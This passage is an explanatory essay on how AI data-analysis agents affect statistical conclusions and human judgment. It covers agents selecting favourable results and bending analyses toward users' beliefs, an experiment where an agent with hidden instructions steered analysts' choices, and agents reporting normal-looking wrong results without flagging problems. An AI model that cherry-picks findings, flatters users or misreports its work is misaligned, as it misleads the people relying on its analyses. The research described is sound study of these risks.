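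The multiplier was also 2.42 in one of the paper's own applications, but there the result remained significant after correction. The researchers, posing as a pro-immigration think tank, asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding about immigration and welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which the client probably would not have wanted. Correction raised its p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299. The multiplier must be estimated separately for each p-value because the p-value determines which samples count as favourable.

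In the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers also tested it on data from three published studies, using a made-up or reshuffled treatment that could have had no effect, and the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The typical multiplier in the simulations was about 19, so the agent's choice of analysis almost always depended on the result.

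The correction can also show when an agent isn't selecting striking results. Researchers asked agents for the most statistically compelling finding in data from a study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs. Three GPT models had multipliers between 1.7 and 2.0, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 and declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its replays. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a significant result in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

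The replay correction needed 640 replays per dataset to reach 5.1%, and it gave no estimate for 19 of the 99 usable datasets because no replay chose the original analysis. It also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the correction detected the increase 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

Some of the method's assumptions would be hard for the firm to meet. A sample of 1,000 customers contains only about 20 cancellations, and an agent might sensibly choose a different analysis for 20 cancellations than for 200. More importantly, the method treats the prompt as fixed. A manager who sees a dull result, rewords the request and tries again adds a human search to the agent's, and the firm can't rerun that search from the start as it can the agent's.

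### Why the experiments disagree

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* also examined immigration and welfare, but found that stating a belief had almost no effect. The researchers told Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Average estimates hardly changed. The number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent concluded that immigration reduces support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be due to chance.

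An explicit request to select supportive results changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. Its supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. The researchers attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. With the ordinary prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, and with the slanted prompt 8 did. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because 18 runs with the slanted prompt ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule. At least 6 of the 8 runs that had a rule must therefore also have ended in support.

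Bertran and colleagues found a similar difference between beliefs and requests in almost 5,000 runs, with four models and three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible shifted the agents' conclusions only modestly, but explicit pressure to find support shifted them much more. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the most insistent one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs made under pressure and less than a quarter of the others. These rejections narrowed the difference but did not remove it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* cites a 2026 working paper by Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford as another case where ordinary framing produced only modest shifts.

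Beliefs probably mattered so much in the experiment with 160 agents partly because the model was older. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part with the same prompts, Sonnet 4.6 behaved as before, with 22 of 37 agents reporting a significant result that supported their own side, while no agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did so.

The design may have mattered too. The original experiment required every agent to fit 100 models and choose one for its final result, which gave a belief many chances to influence that choice. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* let agents decide how many models to run and averaged the results of all of them, which can hide bias in which result an agent chooses as its headline.

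Newer models can still select results. GPT-6-Luna's assigned beliefs about immigration did not affect its analysis, but it showed the worst selection in the simulated trials. With current models, asking for a striking result seems riskier than mentioning a hunch, but the manager still has reason to leave the hunch out because sycophancy can bias a single answer.

The agents worked alone in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether a manager with an agent searches more selectively than the same manager with a spreadsheet. The manager with an agent probably does, because searching now takes so little time and money. In the experiment on beliefs, one run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

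### Fixing the plan first

The most direct safeguard is to choose the analysis before the tool opens the file. For the price rise, the manager would write down what counts as a cancellation, which months and customers to include, what to compare them with, and what result would justify reversing the rise. The last item is easy to forget, but without it the manager can look at any estimate and decide that it is large enough to justify a reversal.

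Researchers call this preregistration when they file a dated copy of the plan where they can't alter it. For most firms, emailing the plan to a colleague would be enough. With an AI tool, the plan should also include the saved prompt and the name of the model.

The timing of an analysis plan matters more with AI agents than with human analysts, because agents look at the data almost immediately. In the minimum-wage experiment, 94% of the agents had inspected the data within the first tenth of their steps. A plan that an agent writes after that point may already reflect what it saw. A plan also doesn't restrain an agent that treats it as a minimum. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run on average, but it ran about 53.

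Following a fixed plan rules out unexpected discoveries, and the plan may turn out to be wrong. If the agent finds that the billing system recorded some cancellations twice, the manager should change the plan and say so in the report.

Another difficulty is that when the data already exist, nobody can verify that the manager wrote the plan before looking at last month's table. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way round this for studies in which a language model labels the data. Suppose the firm has a model read customers' exit comments and mark which ones complain about the price. The manager could keep rewording the instructions until the number of complaints looked impressive. Under the proposal, the manager would fix the instructions in advance, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then use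 the first qualifying model released afterwards. The manager couldn't tune the instructions to that model because it wouldn't exist yet.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labeled scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI, when practically none could have been written by an AI. The researchers tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on models from four companies. In both tasks, a combination that produced a false result on one model did not produce it on the next model about 73% of the time. In a preregistered test with a new model, 6 of 7 false results disappeared.

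That leaves roughly one false result in four. The researchers counted a result as false if it was at least three percentage points too high, which is a lenient standard for a "finding". The method also covers only the labelling, so it would not stop an agent from searching for a favourable way to analyse the labels.

### Searching first and testing later

A fixed plan can't help a manager who doesn't know what to look for. The tool can instead search one part of the data freely and test its best finding on data held out from the search. The test is fair however broad the search was, because the held-out data wasn't used to choose the finding.

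Correcting for multiple tests and splitting the data both make real effects harder to detect. Suppose card payers truly cancel at 2.5% a month and other customers at 1.5%. A single test, chosen in advance and run on all 10,000 customers, would detect this difference about 95% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the figure falls to about 71%. Testing on a held-out half also gives about 71%, assuming the search in the first half picked out payment method.

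The held-out half has to be stored where the agent can't access it, since an agent may read every file in its folder. It can also be used for only one test. If the finding fails and the manager asks the agent for another, the choice of the second finding already depends on what the held-out data showed.

The firm has a better option, because new cancellations arrive every month. The manager can let the tool search last month's data, then write down the best finding and test it on next month's. This keeps the 95% chance of detection, and nobody can have seen the test data in advance. The drawback is that the manager has to wait, and a pattern can change in the meantime if the firm changes its prices again.

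### Logs and parallel analyses

When the manager can't wait, they need at least a log of everything the agent tried. "Card payers cancel more often" is much less convincing when readers know it was the strongest of 26 comparisons. Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should also publish the exact prompts they used, as many already do with their data and code. The manager would have to include prompts from abandoned conversations, which won't be in any agent's log.

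A log is less useful for correcting the p-value. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In runs on samples of the same data, the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended largely on how long the agent happened to search. The count also excludes tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053 for the same finding. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that the Holm correction eliminated the finding even though the agent's list of tests was too short to make the correction valid.

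Running many analyses in parallel shows whether the conclusion depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The manager could have the tool run all 24 versions of the price-rise analysis and show every estimate. If 22 of the estimates fall between 20 and 40 cancellations, a report of 120 needs a very good explanation. But agreement among the 24 versions isn't proof, because they may share a mistake. None of the four choices that define them separates recent joiners from long-standing customers, so if recent joiners were more likely to get the price rise, all 24 estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

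For this firm, I would use the parallel analyses to see how fragile an answer is and next month's data to test it. The replay correction makes more sense for researchers whose data come from a single survey or trial that nobody will repeat.

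## Deciding how far to accept the tool's answer

Suppose the tool attributes 30 of last month's 200 cancellations to the price rise and recommends keeping the new price. The manager can accept the figure fully, partly or not at all. Most research has looked at people who accept a tool's answers too readily.

### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over watching the gauges. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better on the monitoring task.

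Those with the computer made errors of omission, missing problems when it gave no warning, and errors of commission, doing what it recommended even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The firm's manager could make both kinds. If the payment system rejects valid cards for a week and the tool's report leaves this out, a manager who never looks at failed payments makes an error of omission. It would be an error of commission to send a customer a "please stay" discount because the tool recommended it, when the customer's record shows a renewal the day before.

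Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Researchers can check a pilot's judgment that an engine is on fire against the facts. Many choices in a data analysis have no correct answer to compare with, so researchers need another way to tell whether people are thinking for themselves.

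### An agent with preferences set by a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that solves this problem by randomising what the agent recommends. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative had offered its members a voluntary, subsidised advice service, and about 40% had joined. Its board wanted to extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and otherwise to close it, but had not defined productivity.

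The analysts had to make four choices before they could give the board an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each choice, and *现实版“思想钢印”！* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, gives the share of analysts who agreed with the agent.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
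| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the two groups directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | All members | 81% |

Both options were defensible in each case, but a single choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

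For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence was clearly against it.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. They chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured its rival, a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). On the simplest reading, the agent's preference determined 72% of the choices, and half of the remaining 28% matched it by chance.

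Many analysts who followed the agent probably had no opinion of their own to give up. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the experiment, for 77% of the choices the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. For 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But analysts also gave up opinions they already held. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst changed their mind 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. One analyst who changed their mind had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for the plan, then argued for changing two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

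A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending or closing the service in the final recommendation to the board. The agent's direct influence was weaker here. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). An experiment with only 50 analysts could easily miss an effect of that size.

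The analysts did not keep control of the decision, because the agent had already shaped their estimate, and the board's threshold left little to decide once they had it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

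### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to see their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their choices correctly, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

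The 15% figure doesn't show whether the analysts had forgotten where their arguments came from. When asked why they weighted farms equally, analysts whom the agent had convinced would naturally give the reason rather than its source, even if they remembered the source.

They do show that people's accounts of how they reached a conclusion are a poor guide to how much a tool influenced them. Confidence ratings are no better, since analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71 out of 100 and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

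Psychologists found something similar long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but they anchored on those prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it.

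### Why following the agent was not plainly a mistake

The analysts' choices don't count as overreliance, because the agent's option was never wrong. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms can reasonably accept a sound argument for weighting them equally, as a junior colleague would from a senior one. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

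Any harm comes from how other people interpret the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. A board that receives a signed recommendation will probably believe the analyst made those decisions.

Suppose the firm's directors will reverse the price rise if it caused more than 35 cancellations. Counting customers on the day they ask to cancel gives 40, and counting them at the end of the period they have paid for gives 25. If the agent uses the second definition and the manager accepts it without much thought, the directors will keep the price rise. Neither definition is wrong, but the directors may think the manager chose this one carefully when the manager barely considered it.

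The problem grows when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts at ten firms deferred to that agent, they would mostly analyse their data the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the method was right. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus for this reason.

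The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it. That matters little for the main finding, since almost any reasonable analysis would distinguish 86% from 50%, and they reported their borderline result as not significant. A bigger limitation is that they told the agent to argue for one side. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and an ordinary agent might do so more often. The analysts also knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. A manager who knows the firm's customers well might resist the agent's argument more often.

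### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a question is that the data can't answer it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), tests whether people still give that response when an AI tool offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always decline to answer.

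The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer. It was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people in the AI group could ask the live model each question, and in the next three they could ask to see one of its recorded answers. In the last experiment, an answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

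| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people had to ask for its answer or saw it automatically. When no money was at stake, people without AI were right about three times as often as people with it, so access also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

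In the third experiment, people could decline a paid question without losing money. Those without AI answered 27% of these questions correctly, declined 41% and got the other 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question.

Money made people more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and they were right somewhat more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but found no sign of this. Money had a small effect whether or not people had the tool, and the tool's effect remained large even when money was offered.

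The fall in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation, even though the advice was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone who has usually had good answers from AI has some reason to accept its answer that a cartoon turtle is green. People also ought to say "I don't know" less often after consulting a reliable source. The experiments show how much damage bad advice does to people who don't expect it, but they don't show that accepting it was irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

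The manager asking about the price rise faces a similar risk. Before opening the tool, the manager might have admitted having no idea how many customers left because of the price. After seeing a figure of 30, the manager would find that hard to admit, even if the tool got the figure by comparing two months that also differed in other ways.

### Cognitive surrender

*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results of experiments by the psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which a chatbot was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading, where someone uses a tool to support their own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", where someone stops reasoning and adopts the tool's answer as their own.

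In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 people online attempted seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone and others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. People working alone got about 46% right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% right when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, even on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong.

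Those three figures imply that the chatbot would not have to be very good to be worth having. If it is correct on a share r of puzzles, people with access to it score

0.71r + 0.31(1 − r)

and this exceeds 0.46 whenever r is above 0.375. On these puzzles, then, a chatbot that was wrong 60% of the time would still have improved people's average score slightly, assuming they treated it the same way. The reason is that the puzzles were hard and people did badly without help. Anyone who would have got most of them right alone had more to lose.

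Surrender can still do harm despite the calculation. People who opened the chat followed its correct answers more than 90% of the time and its wrong answers about 80% of the time, so they could barely tell them apart. The chatbot helped them only when it was right. Someone who could reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting the correct ones would do much better.

### Expertise, trust, time and stakes

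Expertise gives people only limited protection against relying too much on a tool. IT之家 reports that experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the 50 analysts. This is weak evidence, because all of them had passed a screening test in causal inference and the sample was too small to reveal modest differences. But The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. This may be because an aid that overlooks a cancer does the most harm to readers who would have found it on their own.

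*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the study closest to the manager's task. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had half an hour to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated. Given a single prompt, the agent tends to invent a stand-in for leaving from some of the variables and then predict it from the same variables. The model appears to be about 90% accurate, but that figure does not measure how well it predicts who actually leaves. In the firm's case, this would be like labelling everyone who rarely logs in as a leaver, then finding that rare logins predict leaving. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

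Data science experts scored 51% on questions about what their own analysis had done, compared with 22% for novices. Two experts and no novices noticed the circular reasoning in their model. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Expertise seems to have enabled people to notice the problem only if they stayed involved in the analysis.

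Participants who stayed involved finished less of the task. Those who understood their work well submitted notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest. One expert answered every question about the analysis correctly but finished only an eighth of the task. The study had 20 participants, all from one company, so these figures are better as a source of ideas than as estimates. Anthropic has reported, from a much larger set of Claude Code sessions, that people who know the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from errors. This fits the idea that expertise helps, but success doesn't measure how independently someone decided.

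Trust is more clearly linked to how people feel about their work than to how well they do it. In Ma and colleagues' study, people who were more comfortable delegating to AI felt more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. In the logic puzzles, people who trusted technology more followed wrong answers more often, while people who enjoy thinking hard or are good at solving unfamiliar problems rejected more wrong answers. Among the 50 analysts, however, trust in AI made no reliable difference.

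Time pressure matters less than people often assume. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy, and people kept relying heavily on the chatbot. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Although the AI improved the experts' performance overall, it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, which the researchers defined as wrong advice overturning a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on bad advice, which made their estimates worse.

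The pathologists' 7% and the puzzle solvers' 80% are not comparable. The pathologists had committed to an estimate first, and the 7% counts only correct estimates that they gave up. The puzzle solvers could open the chat before doing any thinking, and the 80% leaves out everyone who never opened it. Still, the pathologists could use their own skill to judge the advice, and this may have protected them.

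Stakes have the most consistent effect. Small payments made people rely on the AI a little less when answering the film questions. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offered half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. If it was the feedback, that is a problem for the manager, who can see from next month's data which flagged customers left but can never find out how many of last month's 200 would have stayed at the old price.

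### Rejecting good advice

Experiments with deliberately bad advice show the harm in accepting it, but people also lose accuracy when they don't look at good advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was correct almost always ended up with the right answer, yet the average score across all participants was only 71%. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. If they opened it 55% of the time, followed it in 92% of those cases and otherwise did as well as people working alone, the expected score would be 0.55 × 92% + 0.45 × 46%, or about 71%. Most of the shortfall would then come from puzzles on which people didn't open the chat.

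Refusing help may have hurt analysts' work in the farming experiment too. The 11 analysts who worked without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who did the same analysis with the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious flaws of method or code in 6 of the 11, and in only 3 of the 50. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI. They may have been less up to date, less skilled at coding, or different in some other way, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how many errors the agent prevented.

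People who form their own estimate first usually give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer when going halfway would have been more accurate. How much this costs depends on how good the adviser is. If the manager's estimates are typically wrong by m and the tool's by t, and the errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the tool's answer a weight of

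w = m² / (m² + t²)

Suppose the manager thinks the price rise caused 60 cancellations, and the tool's estimate is 30. The manager's estimates are typically off by 20 and the tool's by 10.

| Weight on the tool's answer | Combined estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 60 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 50 | 13.7 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 11.2 |
| 4/5 (the best weight) | 36 | 8.9 |
| 1 (accept it fully) | 30 | 10 |

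Moving a third of the way toward the tool's answer is much better than ignoring it, but accepting the answer outright would be better still, and almost as good as the ideal combination. If the manager and the tool were equally accurate, the best weight would be one half, and moving a third of the way would be almost as accurate. A cautious manager therefore loses much more accuracy with an excellent tool than with a mediocre one.

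The formula depends on the errors' independence, which is easy to lose. If a manager tells the tool that the answer is probably around 60, it may give a figure nearer 60 because of sycophancy. A manager who reads the tool's figure before making their own estimate will anchor on it. Managers can avoid both problems by writing down an estimate first and keeping it out of the prompt.

### When acceptance is reasonable

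Accepting an answer is reasonable when it is likely enough to be right for the decision at hand. The film questions set that standard at 50%, because a wrong answer cost as much as a correct one earned. Most decisions set it somewhere else. The firm's $5 discount, for example, persuades one leaver in four to stay, and each customer kept is worth $60. If p is the chance that a flagged customer is about to leave, the expected gain from the offer is

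p × 1/4 × $60 − $5 = $15p − $5

This is positive only if p is above a third. A 14% chance is too low, and so is the 25% for recent joiners. But if a $1 phone call persuaded as many leavers to stay, p would only have to exceed 1/15, or about 7%, and the manager could call everyone on the list, even though the flags would be no more accurate.

For predictions like these, the manager can get p from the tool's record in past months. The tool's general reputation is a poor substitute for a record on similar questions, as the film questions show.

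No such record will exist for the price rise. The manager can instead check whether different choices from the tool's would change the decision. If the estimate stays below the directors' threshold of 35 under both definitions of a cancellation, accepting the tool's definition does no harm. If one definition gives 40 and the other 25, the manager has to choose between them for a reason that comes from the firm, not the tool. For example, a firm worried about lost revenue should count customers when they stop paying. Turner similarly holds that people who sign an analysis should be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

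All of this assumes that the tool did the calculation it describes. A manager who can't confirm that, and who has no reason to prefer one definition, should tell the directors that the firm doesn't yet know whether the price rise caused more than 35 cancellations.

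## Checking the work behind the answer

A tool can describe one calculation and carry out another, and its answer may not reveal the difference. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 data tasks on which an agent had scored zero. On 405 (70%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking result without reporting any problem. The agent reviewed its own work as it went, so the person who asked the question still has to look for errors.

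### Six checks on one figure

Suppose the tool calculated its figure of 30 cancellations as follows. The firm had promised 4,000 long-standing customers that their price wouldn't change, and the other 6,000 now pay more. The tool compared the two groups' cancellation rates, then multiplied the difference by 6,000.

The manager starts by restating the question the tool answered, to catch a correct answer to a different question. The restatement should come from the code, because the tool's explanation may not match the code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns of cases where the explanation says trial accounts were left out but the query includes them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who judged an AI's answers from its explanations worked quickly but were less likely to detect errors. A manager who can't read code can paste it into a new conversation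 and ask what question it answers. Here the reply would begin, "Among customers with a price on record...", although the manager had asked about all customers.

Next, the manager compares the rows that went in with the rows the tool kept. When a price changes, the firm's billing system clears the price field and refills it at the next bill. Twenty customers cancelled after the announcement but before that bill, so their price fields were blank, and the code deleted every row with a blank price.

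| Customers | In the file | Of whom cancelled | After cleaning | Of whom cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New price | 6,000 | 140 (2.3%) | 5,980 | 120 (2.0%) |
| Old price | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | 9,980 | 180 (1.8%) |

Putting the 20 customers back raises the estimate from 30 to 50. The tool had removed only 0.2% of the customers but 10% of the cancellations, so the manager needs to count cancellations as well as rows. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) calls this kind of error a silent data subset and suggests comparing the result with a trusted reference. The manager already has one, since the firm knows that 200 customers cancelled.

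Recomputing one number by hand catches faulty arithmetic, such as a percentage calculated from the wrong total. The manager can filter the original file in a spreadsheet, count 140 cancellations among the 6,000 customers on the new price, and get 2.3%. The manager has to use the original file, because starting from the cleaned table would reproduce the tool's 2.0% and seem to confirm it.

Testing a method on a case with a known answer can reveal that it finds effects where there are none. In the month before the price rise, the right answer is zero, because nobody's price had changed. If the manager runs the same comparison on that month and again gets about 50, something other than the price must account for the difference between the two groups. A single customer can also serve as a known case. If the manager remembers someone who phoned to cancel over the price, that person should appear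 in the tool's table.

Reading the method shows what went wrong. The firm made its promise only to long-standing customers, so all 2,000 recent joiners are on the new price, and recent joiners cancel at 4% a month anyway. The manager should also look at which files the agent used. Scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* wanted to know this as well as whether the final answer was right.

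The last check is to rerun the analysis with one choice changed, which catches a conclusion that depends on that choice. If the manager leaves out the recent joiners, the old and new prices each have 60 cancellations among 4,000 customers. The estimate falls from 50 to zero, although with so few cancellations, the true effect could still be about 20 in either direction. Changing one thing at a time makes the errors easier to tell apart. If the manager had restored the 20 missing customers and removed the recent joiners together, the estimate would have gone straight from 30 to zero.

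A manager who already blamed the price would be tempted to stop checking at 50, which is above the directors' threshold of 35, and recommend reversing the decision. That would be worse than not checking at all, because the original 30 led to the right decision by luck. It is safer to choose the checks in advance and finish them whatever the early ones find.

### How analysts checked an earlier tool

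*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) records how 22 professionals at a software company judged answers from ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. The tool dates from 2023, and the researchers deliberately chose questions it had trouble with, so the study can't show how often current tools fail. But it does show in detail where people look when they check an answer. The analysts could see the tool's explanation, its code and the data at each stage, but they couldn't ask it questions.

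In 41 of 52 checks, the analyst began by asking what the tool had done. Analysts often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. They noticed a possible problem that they hadn't yet settled 31 times, and in 17 of those cases they went to the data next. Analysts' backgrounds also affected how they checked. One software engineer wanted to go straight to the code, while an analyst with experience in finance and accounting compared the tables.

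A weakness of starting from the procedure is that the tool can shape what the analyst expects to find. In one task, which was to count the products that customers had bought in November and returned, the tool counted units instead of distinct products. An analyst used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, saw that the tool's answer matched, and approved it. Looking at the original data could expose errors that the code alone did not. For example, one analyst discovered that a list of top-rated Nivea products had left out everything under the brand name "Nivea Men".

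In 11 of the 39 checks of a wrong answer, the researchers coded no point at which the analyst noticed a possible problem before reaching a verdict or running out of time. In some of these checks, the analyst may have spotted and confirmed the error at once, so this isn't a count of missed errors. People probably miss more errors in ordinary work, because Gu and colleagues had warned the analysts that the answers might be wrong and had shown them an example.

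People may be quicker to look at data when it is their own. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists using Claude Science, a current agent, on their own tissue images. All ten checked images and said that an explanation and code would not be enough without an image. One suspected an error, compared the output with the raw image and found that the agent was right.

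People who know the data well can also explain away a bad result. Another scientist saw some unusually large cells and attributed them to the tissue type, when the agent had outlined them with an unsuitable method. A retention manager who saw 180 cancellations instead of 200 might similarly decide it had been a good month.

### Finishing the task or understanding it

Ma and colleagues had 20 professionals work with an AI agent on a real hiring assessment for data scientists, building a model to predict which employees leave. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers rated how many of the decisions each person kept for themselves. People who kept more decisions tended to finish less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understand their own analysis better (0.73). The way they reviewed the agent's work followed the same pattern.

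| How they reviewed the agent's work | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked questions | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected it | 4 | 16% | 62% |

Validity here measures how well people avoided mistakes such as the circular reasoning in most of these models. Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence is weaker. The four people with the highest validity were all experts, so their skill, rather than delegation, may explain the difference. A similar gap between people who understood their work and those who didn't was not statistically significant. The half-hour limit also made the trade-off harsher than it was for real applicants, who had several days.

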